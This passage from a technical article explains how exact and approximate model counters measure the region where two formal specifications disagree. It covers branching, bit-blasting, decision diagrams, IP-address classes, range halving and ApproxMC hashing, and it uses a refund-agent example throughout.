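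The weak point is the assumption that the translations are independent. If every translation of A contains the same mistake, the mistake looks like real disagreement. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a model 30 times to formalise a short programming task. The most common wrong version appeared eight times and the correct one five times, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong one.

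Their remedy is to have the model write the specification in two small formal languages, designed to express the same meaning through different structures. They accept a result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Among pairs in which both versions were wrong, the share with the same wrong meaning fell modestly, from 25% to 22% on one set of programming tasks and from 10% to 6% on another. Depending on the model and the tasks, between 50% and 81% of the accepted specifications passed the researchers' tests of correctness, so agreement between the two versions does not prove that they are correct.

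Using different models for different translations may also help. Mostofa and colleagues had one model write each policy and another derive test requests and expected verdicts from the same code and documents. For Cedar, policies and tests agreed on 82% to 87% of requests. Two reviewers checked a sample and found 7% of the Cedar tests faulty, so bad tests could explain up to half of the disagreement. Mostofa and colleagues also warn that the policies and tests may contain the same errors, since both come from the same sources.

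When translations of the same text disagree, someone should check an input on which they differ against the text. Often the text is clear and one translation is wrong, but sometimes the text is ambiguous. For example, one task that Dai and colleagues studied is to decide whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another, and its description does not cover the case of an empty word. Eight of the ten translations into one formal language gave "no" for that case, while all ten into the other gave "yes". More translations would not have resolved this, because only the person who wrote the task can say which answer is right. Until that person does, the affected inputs should be grouped with the open cases but counted separately.

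## Counting the region exactly

A simple loop over the refund agent's inputs, of which there are about a million, is enough to find all 90,043 disagreements. But each added true/false field doubles the number of inputs to check. Checking every combination of 64 such fields would take 585 years at a billion inputs per second.

A solver can also list only the disagreements by excluding each one it finds before searching for the next. Sarker, Satter and Bultan (2026) tried this on pairs of programs in *Quantitative Symbolic Patch Impact Analysis* and found an average of 14,871 solutions within a two-minute limit. The refund agent's region is six times that size, even though its rules are tiny. Exact counters are faster because they count whole blocks of inputs at once.

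### Branching, splitting and reusing results

An exact counter works much like a person counting by hand. The earlier count of the B-only inputs, 21 × (256 + 91) = 7,287, treated refunds with and without a supervisor's approval as separate cases. Splitting the inputs into cases like this is called branching, and the total is the sum of the branches' counts. Within each branch, the limits on amount and age do not affect each other, so their counts multiply.

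The A-only inputs, which all have a verified customer and no approval, are quicker to count by subtraction. A permits 501 × 256 of the inputs with those two values, and B also permits 500 × 91 of these:

501 × 256 − 500 × 91 = 128,256 − 45,500 = 82,756

This subtraction is safe because it removes only inputs that A permits. In general, the size of "A and not B" is |A| − |A and B|, so the whole region has size

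|D| = |A| + |B| − 2 × |A and B|

For the refund agent, this is 390,400 + 314,931 − 2 × 307,644 = 90,043. Counting these three sets may be easier than counting the two difference formulas, because none of the three requires negating a specification.

General-purpose counters apply the same ideas to formulas over true/false variables. The formula is usually a list of clauses, each of which is an "or" of variables or their negations, and a solution has to satisfy every clause. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *gDMC*, describe the standard procedure:

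1. Fix every variable whose value follows directly from a clause.
2. If some clause can no longer hold, return 0. If every clause already holds, return 2^k, where k is the number of variables that are still free.
3. If the remaining clauses came up before, return the count stored for them in the cache.
4. If the remaining clauses fall into groups that share no variables, count each group separately and multiply the results.
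5. Otherwise, choose a variable, count the solutions with it true and with it false, add the two counts and store the sum.

If a variable drops out of the formula without getting a value, the count doubles, because both values work.

*The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023* (Fichte and Hecher, 2024) uses the example "(a or b) and (c or d)". The two clauses share no variables and have three solutions each, so the formula has 3 × 3 = 9 solutions. With 20 such clauses, multiplying 20 small counts would give the total of 3,486,784,401. The choice of variable in step 5 is therefore important. Good counters choose variables that connect otherwise separate groups of clauses, so that the formula splits into independent groups once those variables have values.

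The cache can store wrong counts because counters, like SAT solvers, learn new clauses from dead ends, and a learned clause can distort the count of a group. In Xu and colleagues' example, one group consists of the clause "x4 or x5", which has three solutions. A clause learned elsewhere forces x4 to be true, so the counter stores 2 instead of 3. Xu and colleagues prove that this can happen only if some group in the same branch has no solutions. That branch then contributes 0 anyway, but a later branch that reuses the 2 could be miscounted. Counters therefore have to delete such entries when they find a group without solutions.

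Branches can run on different processors, but the count isn't complete until the last one finishes. Xu and colleagues' system, gDMC, lets idle processors take over work from busy ones. On 128 processor cores, with 15 minutes per formula, it solved more competition problems than three earlier distributed counters, the best of which solved 108. However, if each added variable doubles the work, 127 working processors can handle only about seven more variables than one processor can in the same time.

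### Turning numbers into bits

A counter of this kind needs amounts and ages encoded as true/false variables. The refund agent's amount takes 10 bits and the order's age takes 8. With the two yes/no fields, that makes 20 variables, whose 2^20 combinations are exactly the valid inputs. If the highest amount were $1,000, 10 bits would still allow values up to 1,023, and a validity constraint would have to exclude the last 23.

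Bit-blasting translates each numeric operation into a circuit of logic gates over these bits. *CSB* (Shaw and Meel, 2026) presents csb, a tool that bit-blasts a formula and passes the result to a counter. Comparisons and additions need fairly small circuits, but multiplication needs much larger ones, because multiplying two 32-bit numbers starts with 32 × 32 = 1,024 partial products.

Writing a circuit as clauses usually requires helper variables for the outputs of its gates, and these must not change the count. The second condition in specification B shows the danger. It holds if a supervisor has approved, or if the amount is below 500 and the order is at most 90 days old. Treated as three yes/no facts, these have eight combinations, and the condition holds in five. Now let a helper h stand for "below 500 and at most 90 days old", so that the condition becomes "approved or h":

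| What the clauses require of h | Solutions |
|---|---|
| h is true exactly when both facts hold | 5 |
| h is true only if both facts hold | 6 |

The second version has an extra solution because h can be true or false when all three facts hold. A SAT solver can use either version, since both have a solution, but a counter needs the first. csb defines its helpers in this two-way form, so each input has exactly one matching set of helper values.

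The solver's simplifications can also change the count. The formula "verified or small amount" has three solutions. A solver searching for one solution can safely set "verified" to true, since it never needs to be false, but this leaves only two solutions to count. Shaw and Meel built csb on an existing solver, STP, and switched off all the simplifications that might change the count. They also inspected the circuit for each operation and tested the circuits on 3-bit numbers.

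A projected count includes only chosen variables and counts each combination of their values once. This can remove the effect of carelessly defined helper variables. In the example above, counting only the three original facts gives 5 in both versions. A projected count can also show how many values of particular fields involve disagreement. Projected onto the amount, the refund agent's region has 501 members, because A and B disagree on at least one request for every amount from $0 to $500. Projected onto the two yes/no fields, it has three of the four possible members, because A and B disagree on no refunds to verified customers with a supervisor's approval.

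### Decision diagrams and compiled forms

A counter that starts again for every question repeats much of its work. Decision diagrams, which Margrave used to compare policies, store the branching so that later counts are fast. Here is a diagram for "the order is at most 90 days old", with one node for each of the eight bits, from the largest to the smallest:

| Bit worth | If 0 | If 1 | Share of solutions |
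|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | next bit | no | 91/256 |
| 64 | yes | next bit | 91/128 |
| 32 | next bit | no | 27/64 |
| 16 | yes | next bit | 27/32 |
| 8 | yes | next bit | 11/16 |
| 4 | next bit | no | 3/8 |
| 2 | yes | next bit | 3/4 |
| 1 | yes | no | 1/2 |

One pass from the bottom up fills in the last column. "Yes" has share 1, "no" has share 0, and each node's share is the average of the shares at its two exits. The top node's share is 91/256, and multiplying by 256 gives 91 ages. The same pass works for the A-only inputs, whose diagram has only 20 nodes if the yes/no fields come first, then the amount, then the age. The top node's share there is 20,689/262,144, and multiplying by 2^20 gives 82,756 inputs.

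The time for this pass depends on the size of the diagram, not on how many inputs it covers. The size can depend heavily on the order of the variables. Suppose a rule requires the refund to equal the price paid, and both are 10-bit numbers. If each refund bit is followed by the matching price bit, the diagram has 30 nodes. Putting all the refund bits first raises that to 3,069, because the diagram then needs a separate branch for each of the 1,024 possible refund amounts.

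Other compiled forms also record the independent groups that a counter finds. The result is a circuit of "and" and "or" gates in which every "or" joins branches that exclude each other, and every "and" joins parts that share no variables. Replacing "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication gives the count. After compiling the region once, an analyst could fix the order's age or the supervisor's decision and get each new count in a single pass through the circuit. In *Model Counting*, a report on an expert meeting, Marquis, Hashimoto and Fichte (2026) describe this fast, repeated counting as a main attraction of compilation.

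A single diagram can also become too large for the computer's memory. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, where they studied models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. The thresholds in the trees divide the possible inputs into cells, and the output is constant within each cell. Naik and colleagues wanted to count the cells in which changing only certain features, such as a person's race or age, could shift the output by more than a set amount.

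The researchers tested four methods on 3,194 problems, allowing half an hour and 4 GB of memory per problem. Building one diagram for the whole model solved 153 problems. Ganak, a leading exact counter for clauses, solved 721, and the approximate counter ApproxMC solved 579. XCount, the researchers' own tool, solved 1,552. It first fixes two settings of the chosen features, which rules out many branches of the trees, and then builds a small diagram for each pair of settings. The count for each diagram is exact, but the same cell can appear in several diagrams, so XCount combines them by random sampling. This makes the total an estimate that very probably lies close to the true count.

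### How far the tools reach

Exact counters are still improving. Soos and Meel (2025) report in *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter* that Ganak2, a new version of Ganak, counted 1,121 of 1,600 past competition problems within an hour each, compared with 1,032 for the previous best approach. "Probabilistic exact" means that a count has a small, controlled chance of being wrong, because the cache recognises earlier subproblems by a short code that two different subproblems could share. Some counters in the latest competition also recognise subproblems that are identical except for variable names, according to a talk that Marquis and colleagues summarise.

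Shaw and Meel's results are closer to the problem of comparing specifications, because their formulas contain numbers. They tested csb on 661 formulas from areas such as software verification and cryptography, with an hour for each. The exact mode uses Ganak and the approximate mode uses ApproxMC:

| Formulas solved, out of 661 | Exact | Approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Counting over all variables | 418 | 640 |
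| Counting over chosen variables | 643 | 659 |

The best earlier tool for such formulas, which was also approximate, solved 111. Projected counting is harder in theory, because the counter must check that the other variables can complete each combination of values for the chosen ones, but it was easier here, probably because there were far fewer combinations to count. Shaw and Meel had chosen 30% of the variables at random for all but one family of formulas.

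Neither exact nor approximate counters are better in general. Approximate counting solved many more of Shaw and Meel's formulas, but Ganak beat ApproxMC on the tree models. Marquis and colleagues write that exact methods now often outperform approximate ones. Both are worth trying on a sample of the real specifications before choosing one.

Even an exact counting method can give a wrong result if very large counts are rounded. Fichte and Hecher's survey separates counters that store whole numbers of any length from those that may lose precision. Xu and colleagues criticise an earlier distributed counter, DMC, for summing its results in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The usual 64-bit format cannot represent every whole number above 2^53, or about 9 × 10^15, and Quacky's counts for cloud policies go far beyond that. If |A| and |A and B| are both near 2^100 and differ by a thousand, rounding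 can make the computed difference zero.

### Grouping inputs that the rules treat alike

Sometimes the structure of the rules makes a general counter unnecessary. Amazon's Block Public Access feature detects policies that open a customer's data to the public, partly by checking IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues explain in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (2024) that AWS considers a policy public if it admits requests from more than 2^24 addresses, about 16.8 million, because a single company can own a block of that size. The check must give an exact answer within three seconds, and the policies contain text patterns that most counters cannot handle.

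The solution is to divide the addresses into classes that the policy treats alike. In the paper's example, Alice may connect from addresses that start with 14 or 15, and Bob from addresses that start with 20 or 21. Another statement blocks everything that starts with 14. This gives three classes that matter:

| Addresses starting with | Size of class | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2^24 | no |
| 15 | 2^24 | yes |
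| 20 or 21 | 2^25 | yes |

In one query, an ordinary SMT solver tests one address from each class and adds up the sizes of the classes the policy allows. The total is 50,331,648, so the policy is public.

Some solvers cannot combine text patterns with addition, so D'Antoni and colleagues also wrote a version without addition. It precomputes the smallest combinations of classes that would exceed the limit. Here these are "20 or 21" alone, and 14 together with 15. The solver then checks whether the policy allows all the classes in at least one of these combinations. An additional solver could run this version, and it was the fastest on 15% of the policies.

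Tests on 700,000 randomly chosen policies with IP addresses gave an answer within three seconds in 99.999% of cases. The version with addition timed out on 13 policies and the other on 7. Many of the policies were easy, since an earlier simplification step left only 225,215 to analyse, and the average number of classes was 1.1. Even among those 225,215, fewer than one in 10,000 timed out.

The same query could compare two policies if it were applied to a difference formula. It would then show whether a new version admits more than a given number of addresses that the old version refused.

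Grouping also works for the refund agent. Its rules divide the amounts into four ranges (0–20, 21–499, 500 and above 500) and the ages into two. With the two yes/no fields, that makes 32 classes. Testing one input from each finds the seven on which A and B disagree:

| Customer | Supervisor | Amount | Order age | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verified | not approved | 0–20 | over 90 | 3,465 |
| verified | not approved | 21–499 | over 90 | 79,035 |
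| verified | not approved | 500 | up to 90 | 91 |
| verified | not approved | 500 | over 90 | 165 |
| unverified | approved | 0–20 | up to 90 | 1,911 |
| unverified | approved | 0–20 | over 90 | 3,465 |
| unverified | not approved | 0–20 | up to 90 | 1,911 |

The seven classes where the specifications disagree contain 90,043 inputs, or 8.59% of the total. This count took 32 tests instead of more than a million. Ignoring the class sizes would give seven out of 32, or 21.9%. Naik and colleagues' counts for tree models have this limitation, since they count each cell once however many inputs it contains.

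This method requires each condition to concern a single field. A rule that a refund must not exceed the price paid links two fields. If the price was $40, refunds of $40 and $41 get different verdicts, so every amount up to the highest price may need its own class. The number of classes can also grow exponentially as the rules become more complex. D'Antoni and colleagues limit this growth by forming classes only for IP addresses and leaving all other fields to the solver.

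### Halving ranges

Sarker and colleagues use a different shortcut to measure how much a security patch changes a program. Their measure is the share of inputs, all weighted equally, on which the program's outputs before and after the patch differ. A solver checks whether the two versions agree on every input in a range and, if not, whether they differ on every input in it. If neither is true, the method halves the range and repeats the check on each half.

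One example is a Linux patch that makes a function reject values above 536,870,911 in a field that can hold values up to 4,294,967,295. The original and patched versions differ on every value in the upper half of the field's range, in the upper half of what remains, and in the upper half of what remains after that. They agree on every value in the lowest eighth. Three halvings are therefore enough to show that the patch affects 87.5% of inputs.

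The search stops after a fixed number of halvings, which was eight for programs with one input. A range that is still mixed does not count as agreement, so the result is a lower bound on agreement, and subtracting it from 100% gives an upper bound on the size of the disagreement region. Eight halvings leave pieces of 1/256 of the range, or about 17 million values for a 32-bit number, so the upper bound can be far too high when the region is small. A second search narrows in on zero, where programs agree more often, and then tries to extend any agreeing range it finds. The tool keeps the better of the two results for each input.

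Programs with several inputs are harder. Halving the ranges of five inputs together four times produces up to 2^20 boxes. Halving one input's range at a time produces about 80 ranges in total, but a range then counts as agreement only if the two versions agree there for all values of the other inputs.

Looking at one number at a time fails for a Linux patch that rejects a request if either of two numbers is negative. The patched and unpatched versions agree only when both numbers are non-negative, which is a quarter of all combinations. Checking one number alone finds no agreement, because the other could still be negative. Halving the ranges of both numbers together finds the agreeing quarter at the first step.

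Searching one field at a time would also give a poor result for the refund specifications. A and B agree for every amount above $500, whatever the other fields contain, but no other value of any single field guarantees agreement. The search could therefore establish agreement on at most 523 of the 1,024 amounts, or 51.1% of inputs. The resulting upper bound on the disagreement region, 48.9%, is correct but not much use, because it is nearly six times the true share of 8.59%.

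The method did well on Sarker and colleagues' 118 pairs of programs. Ninety pairs came from real security patches for Linux, Qemu and FFmpeg, and 28 came from a benchmark for equivalence checking. The table shows how often each method produced a condition for agreement and a percentage within its time limit:

| Method | Pairs with a result |
|---|---|
| Range halving, one input at a time | 81.4% |
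| SearchMC (statistical counter) | 61.7% |
| Ganak (exact counter) | 50.5% |
| qCoral (statistical counter) | 39.5% |
| ABC (exact counter for text and numbers) | 18.6% |

The researchers worked out the true figure by hand for 65 pairs, and range halving matched it in 86.2% of cases. On the 42 pairs with more than one input, halving one input at a time gave a better bound than halving all inputs at once in 21 cases and a worse one in 13.

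The comparison with the counters is less clear than it looks in the table. Before counting, Sarker and colleagues had to remove the programs' output variables from the formula, and this step alone failed in 22% of cases. Constraint specifications only permit or forbid, so their difference formulas have no output variables to remove, and the counters might do better on these formulas. A lower bound is also easier to produce than a full count.

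In a separate test, the researchers checked whether the share of affected inputs can reveal a bad patch. They used 50 programs, each with a good patch and an over-restrictive one that removed the vulnerability by, for example, replacing the input with a fixed safe value. On average, the over-restrictive patches changed the program's behaviour on 96.65% of inputs and the good ones on 29.03%. The gap is partly a result of the design, because most of the over-restrictive patches came from GPT-4o, a language model the researchers used to write patches of this kind.

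A large share of affected inputs isn't by itself evidence of a mistake. Of the real patches, 36.25% affected over 90% of inputs, while a fifth affected less than 10%. If most inputs trigger a vulnerability, a correct patch has to affect most of them. Likewise, when two constraint specifications are compared, a large A-only count may be an intended effect of B.

### When to give up exact counting

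Running an exact counter for longer often helps little. In Shaw and Meel's projected counting tests, csb's exact mode solved 607 formulas within a minute and only 36 more in the next 59 minutes. It is reasonable to start with a short run on each difference formula. If that fails, it may help to drop fields that neither rule uses, group values that both rules treat alike, or count each branch of a yes/no field separately.

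If the decision depends only on whether the region is smaller than some limit, a bound on its size may be enough. Suppose a company accepts a new specification only if it changes the verdict on less than 10% of inputs. An upper bound of 6% shows that the specification meets this condition, and a lower bound of 15% shows that it doesn't.

An exact total can also be more precise than the specifications. In the earlier example with three translations of each refund rule, correcting for translation error changed the figure by almost 3%, so its last digits mean little. An estimate within a few percent would be just as useful, and approximate counters can often provide one when an exact counter runs out of time.

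## Estimating the count with random hashing

An approximate counter randomly divides all inputs into cells of roughly equal size. It then lists the disagreements in one cell and multiplies that count by the number of cells. A solver can often list a few dozen inputs quickly even when the whole region is far too large to list.

Approximate counting is also much easier in theory than exact counting. Work building on Stockmeyer (1983) showed that an approximate counter needs only random choices and a polynomial number of calls to an NP oracle, a program that decides NP questions such as whether a formula has a solution. In practice, a SAT solver serves as the oracle. Meel (2017) notes in *Constrained Counting and Sampling* that Stockmeyer's own procedure used a more powerful oracle. The later procedure was still impractical because each call involved a formula with many more variables than the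 original.

ApproxMC, which Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi presented in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013), avoids this growth and handles formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. The approximate mode of csb runs ApproxMC on bit-blasted formulas. A newer tool, pact, applies the same method to formulas that also contain real numbers.

### One estimate, step by step

Parity constraints, also known as XOR constraints, define the cells. To make one, the counter includes each true/false variable with probability one half. It then requires either an odd or an even number of the included variables to be true, chosen by a coin flip.

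For the refund agent, a constraint might require an odd number of these four variables to be true: "verified", the amount bits worth 256 and 4, and the age bit worth 1. A $300 refund to a verified customer on a 120-day-old order makes three of them true, so it stays in the count. The same request a day later makes all four true, so it is excluded. A typical constraint would include about ten of the 20 variables.

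Each constraint keeps about half of the disagreements, so m constraints divide the inputs into 2^m cells and keep one of them. The full procedure is:

1. Ask the solver for disagreements one at a time, up to a threshold, which is 73 at the usual settings. If they run out before that, return their number, which is exact.
2. Otherwise, draw a list of random parity constraints.
3. Find the smallest m for which the first m constraints leave fewer than 73 disagreements.
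4. Multiply the number left by 2^m.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new constraints, and report the median of the estimates.

Ten constraints leave an average of 88 of the refund agent's 90,043 disagreements, which is too many. Eleven leave an average of 44. If a run with 11 constraints ends with 41 disagreements in the cell, its estimate is 41 × 2,048 = 83,968, or 6.7% too low.

Step 3 can skip values of m because adding a constraint from the list can only remove disagreements. The counter can double m until the cell is small enough, then narrow down m from there. The first version of ApproxMC drew fresh constraints for each m and tried 1, 2, 3 and so on. When Meel and colleagues changed this in ApproxMC2, the number of solver calls for one formula with 15,475 variables fell from 34,815 to 2,308, and the running time fell from nearly six hours to half an hour.

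### Why one cell is representative

A fixed rule could split the region very unevenly. For example, dividing it by whether the customer is verified would put 82,756 disagreements on one side and 7,287 on the other. Random parity constraints rarely do this because they are pairwise independent, which means that knowing one input satisfies them doesn't change the probability that any other given input does.

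With a single constraint, the coin flip between odd and even gives every input a 1/2 chance of satisfying it. Two different inputs differ in at least one variable, and the counter includes that variable with probability 1/2. Including it changes whether the two inputs have the same parity, so they have the same parity with probability 1/2. Both therefore satisfy the constraint with probability 1/4, as if they were independent. With m constraints, the chance is 1/2^m for each input and 1/4^m for both.

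Let c be the number of disagreements in the cell. Its mean is μ = |D| / 2^m. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus a term for each pair, and pairwise independence makes all the pair terms zero. This leaves

Var(c) = |D| × (1/2^m) × (1 − 1/2^m) ≤ μ

The standard deviation is therefore at most √μ. For the refund agent with 11 constraints, this is 6.6 disagreements, or 15% of the mean. Any cell with 25 to 72 disagreements gives an estimate within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. The chance that a cell has 24 or fewer is at most 11% by Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its mean.

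### From one estimate to a guarantee

The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. If the true count is N, the (ε, δ) guarantee promises that

N / (1 + ε) ≤ estimate ≤ (1 + ε) × N

with probability at least 1 − δ. The usual settings are ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. For the refund agent, the estimate then lies between 50,024 and 162,077 at least 80% of the time, and the 83,968 from the example run is inside this range.

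A single run can miss the range because its cell is unusual or because the search stops at the wrong number of constraints. Meel adds up the probabilities of these failures and proves that a run misses with probability at most 0.36 for any formula. That is too high for a guarantee, but the median of several runs is more reliable because it misses only if at least half of the runs miss in the same direction. An average would be less safe because one run with a very large error could throw it off.

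If each run misses with probability 0.36, independently of the others, the chance that at least half of them miss falls as follows:

| Runs | Chance that at least half miss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 9 | 19% |
| 21 | 9% |
| 67 | 0.9% |

Meel's formula for the number of runs is 17 × log₂(3/δ), rounded up, which gives 67 for δ = 0.2, although the table shows that nine would be enough. Yang and Meel (2023) report in *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting* that ApproxMC therefore directly calculates the smallest odd number of runs that is sufficient. With ε = 0.8, it needed 21 runs for δ = 0.1 and 117 for δ = 0.001.

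The new method cuts these numbers to 5 and 19 by raising very small cell counts to a preset minimum. This makes sense because the search stops at the first cell below the threshold. With one constraint fewer, the cell held at least 73 disagreements, so a cell with far fewer than half that number is probably small by chance. On 1,890 test formulas, the new method was four times as fast as ApproxMC and solved 204 more.

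### What more precision costs

The threshold for the cell size depends on ε. Shaw and Meel (2025), in *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains*, use this formula in pact:

threshold = 1 + 9.84 × (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) × (1 + 1/ε)²

At ε = 0.8 it gives about 73. For the refund agent, smaller tolerances have these effects:

| ε | Threshold | Constraints needed | Guaranteed range |
|---|---|---|---|
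| 0.8 | 73 | 11 | 50,024 to 162,077 |
| 0.4 | 156 | 10 | 64,316 to 126,060 |
| 0.1 | 1,300 | 7 | 81,857 to 99,047 |
| 0.05 | 4,547 | 5 | 85,755 to 94,545 |

Halving a small ε roughly quadruples the number of disagreements the solver may have to list in each cell. Lei, Takisaka and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting*, found that earlier researchers had chosen this threshold, with its constant of 9.84, to simplify a proof. By searching for the fastest settings that still keep the guarantee, they made ApproxMC 1.65 to 2.46 times as fast.

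A user who sees only the estimate of 83,968 has to divide and multiply it by 1.8 to get the range for the true count, which is 46,649 to 151,142. The uniform share is therefore between 4.4% and 14.4%. This range is wide, but it is precise enough for many comparisons. In the earlier example, two edits both earned the label "stricter", but one affected 256 inputs and the other 128,256. Estimates within a factor of 1.8 would be enough to tell them apart.

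Estimates are usually much closer than the guarantee requires. On 64 formulas with known counts, Shaw and Meel found that pact's error averaged 3% and never exceeded 26%. Most of these formulas had only 100 to 500 solutions, so pact needed few constraints, but the error should be similar for larger counts. A single estimate for the refund agent has a standard deviation of about 15%, and taking the median of 67 runs would reduce this to roughly 2%.

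A report should state the tolerance the user set, not the accuracy the tool usually achieves. Meel warns that good results at ε = 0.8 do not justify promising an error of 4%, because guaranteeing that error would require a smaller ε and more solver calls.

### Very small regions

The guarantee limits the error relative to the region's size, not the size of the whole input space. Suppose two specifications have 60 true/false variables and disagree on exactly one input. The solver returns this input and then finds no other, so the counter reports an exact count of 1 after two solver calls. Plain random sampling would need about 10^18 draws on average to hit the input once.

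With 100 variables, the same share, one in 2^60, would be about 1.1 trillion disagreements. The counter would need 34 constraints to reduce these to an average of 64, and the guarantee would be the same as for the refund agent. The number of constraints grows only with the logarithm of the count, so a rare disagreement takes little more work to measure than a common one. Individual solver calls can still be slow if the formula is hard.

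### Count the difference, not the two totals

Subtracting the exact count |A and B| from |A| gave 390,400 − 307,644 = 82,756 A-only inputs for the refund agent. Subtracting estimates does not preserve their accuracy guarantee, because each estimate's error is relative to a large total, and the difference between the totals is much smaller.

Suppose a counter estimates both totals and each estimate lies within the promised range. The difference could still be anywhere between these limits:

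| ε for both counts | Lowest difference | Highest difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −336,870 | 531,807 |
| 0.1 | 16,501 | 149,764 |
| 0.01 | 75,814 | 89,706 |

At the usual setting of ε = 0.8, the estimated count can even be negative. At ε = 0.01 the estimate is useful, but the threshold formula allows cells of about 101,000 solutions. This is more than the number of A-only inputs, so the solver could list all of those inputs with less computation.

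The problem is worse for small edits. Changing "at most 500" to "below 500" in specification A reduces the number of permitted inputs from 390,400 to 390,144. If each estimate can be off by 1%, their difference can be off by about 7,800 in either direction, although the true difference is 256.

The solution is to directly count the inputs that satisfy "valid and A and not B". With ε = 0.8, the estimate for the refund agent then has the chosen probability of lying between 45,976 and 148,961. For the edit from "at most 500" to "below 500", two hash constraints would leave an average of 64 of the 256 inputs.

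If the A-only and B-only estimates are each within a factor of 1.8 of the true count, their sum is within a factor of 1.8 of the true total. The two failure probabilities add up, so a user who wants 80% confidence in the total can set δ = 0.1 for each count.

Dividing one estimate by another multiplies their possible error factors. At ε = 0.8, each estimate can be off by a factor of 1.8, so their ratio can be off by a factor of 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24. The true share of A's permissions that B would withdraw is 21.2%, but the estimate could be anywhere from 6.5% to 69%. The uniform share avoids this problem when the number of valid inputs is known exactly.

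### How often a single hash goes badly wrong

Some draws of the constraints, known as hashes, give much worse estimates than others. For the refund agent, A and B never disagree about amounts above $500, so the amount bit worth 512 is false in every disagreement. If some of the 11 constraints combine into a condition on this bit alone, half of the cells will be empty and the other half will hold twice as many disagreements as they should, so the estimate will be either zero or about double the true count. The 11 constraints can combine in 2,047 ways, each with a 1 in 2^20 chance of producing this condition, so it happens in about 0.2% of draws.

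*Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (Thornton, November 2026) measured this effect on 277 outputs of benchmark circuits with 9 to 24 inputs, which were small enough to calculate the exact spread of the estimates from each hash. Thornton called a hash catastrophic if the standard deviation of its estimates was more than a quarter of the true count. This was true of 4.2% of random hashes, while the typical hash had a standard deviation of 1.3%.

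A catastrophic hash does not always give a bad estimate, because the chosen cell may happen to be a good one. In a second test, Thornton measured how often the reported count itself was wrong:

| Reported count | Off by more than a factor of 1.8 | Off by more than a factor of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Single estimate | 1.69% | 5.16% |
| Median of three | 0.03% | 0.53% |
| Median of nine | 0.00% | 0.00% |

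This test used a fixed number of constraints for each circuit output. When Thornton had the counter search for the number instead, as ApproxMC2 does, the estimate from a single run was off by more than a factor of 1.8 in 1.04% of cases on average and in 5% for the worst output. On 63 formulas from ApproxMC's benchmark set, single runs were off by more than that factor 0.5% of the time, and the median of three runs never was.

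These rates are far below the proven limit of 36%, so the method for calculating the number of runs is very conservative. But the evidence comes from easier cases, because Thornton could check an estimate only if an exact counter had finished, and for the formulas it had to finish within a minute. People who use an approximate counter because exact counting failed have harder formulas, for which only the proven limit is certain.

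First finding the conditions that all solutions share makes it possible to avoid the worst hashes. For the refund agent, this would take at most 21 solver calls and show that the 512 bit is always false. Choosing constraints that avoid such conditions reduced the miss rate on circuits from 1.04% to 0.55%. On the 63 formulas, however, the rate was 0.9% with chosen constraints and 0.5% with random ones. Repeating the run with fresh constraints is simpler and removes nearly all the bad results in both tests.

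### Which formulas the tools can handle

Parity constraints are hard for ordinary SAT solvers, especially when they contain many variables. The helper variables from bit-blasting would make the constraints longer, but the counter can leave them out because the input bits determine their values. The preprocessing tool Arjun looks for a small set of variables that determines all the others, and the counter builds its constraints from that set alone. In Shaw and Meel's tests of csb, ApproxMC solved 473 more of the 661 formulas with this step than without it.

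Simply using fewer variables in each constraint is risky. Meel criticises experiments that used constraints of one, two or four variables, because the proofs of accuracy do not hold for constraints that short.

With preprocessing, csb's approximate mode failed on 3% of the formulas. Specifications made up of whole numbers and yes/no fields produce formulas of this kind, so an approximate count is realistic for them. The low failure rate may not hold for policies with long text fields, because the widest value in the test formulas had 156 bits, enough for about 20 characters.

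The results for formulas that mix discrete and continuous variables are much weaker. For example, if a specification depends on a risk score that can be any number between 0 and 1, pact counts the combinations of the discrete fields for which at least one score leads to a disagreement. It doesn't measure how many scores do so.

In Shaw and Meel's tests, pact solved 456 of 3,119 formulas within an hour each, while the best earlier tool solved 83. The earlier tool gains precision by joining several copies of the formula, which makes each solver call harder. Shaw and Meel tested only formulas for which a solver could find a solution within five seconds, but pact still failed on 85% of them, so finding one solution quickly doesn't show that a count will finish.

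The success rate also depends heavily on the type of formula. pact solved 117 of the 129 formulas that combine bit-vectors with floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for decimals, but only 284 of the 2,713 that combine bit-vectors with arrays, which made up most of the test set. The overall success rate of 14.6% therefore doesn't reliably predict how pact will do on a particular pair of specifications, and a trial on a few typical pairs would be more informative.

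A timeout doesn't indicate how large the region is. If a company compares hundreds of policy pairs and averages only the counts that finish, the average covers only the pairs that were easy to count. The report should separately state how many pairs timed out.

An interrupted count may still be useful. Meel found that many timeouts occurred after the counter had completed some of its runs. The median of the completed runs is a valid estimate, but with lower confidence. For example, if nine of 67 planned runs have finished, their median is within the tolerance with a probability of at least 81%.

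If even one run is too slow, a faster test can roughly estimate the region's size. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (Li, Jiang and Xue, 2026) describes a method that adds a fixed number of parity constraints and checks only whether any solution remains. For the refund agent, 14 constraints leave about 5.5 disagreements on average, and the chance that none remains is at most 18%. With 19 constraints, the average is 0.17, so the chance that any remains is at most 17%. Repeating each test several times and taking the majority answer would place the region between thousands and millions of inputs, without listing the inputs in any cell.

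## Weighting inputs by how often they occur

To compute the deployment share, a counter adds up the probabilities of the inputs on which the two specifications disagree, instead of counting those inputs. This sum is a weighted model count.

### Turning probabilities into weights

The usual method gives each true/false variable two weights, one for each value. The weight of a solution is the product of the weights of its values, and the weighted model count of a formula is the sum of the weights of its solutions. If the variables are independent and each pair of weights adds to 1, this count is the probability that a random input satisfies the formula.

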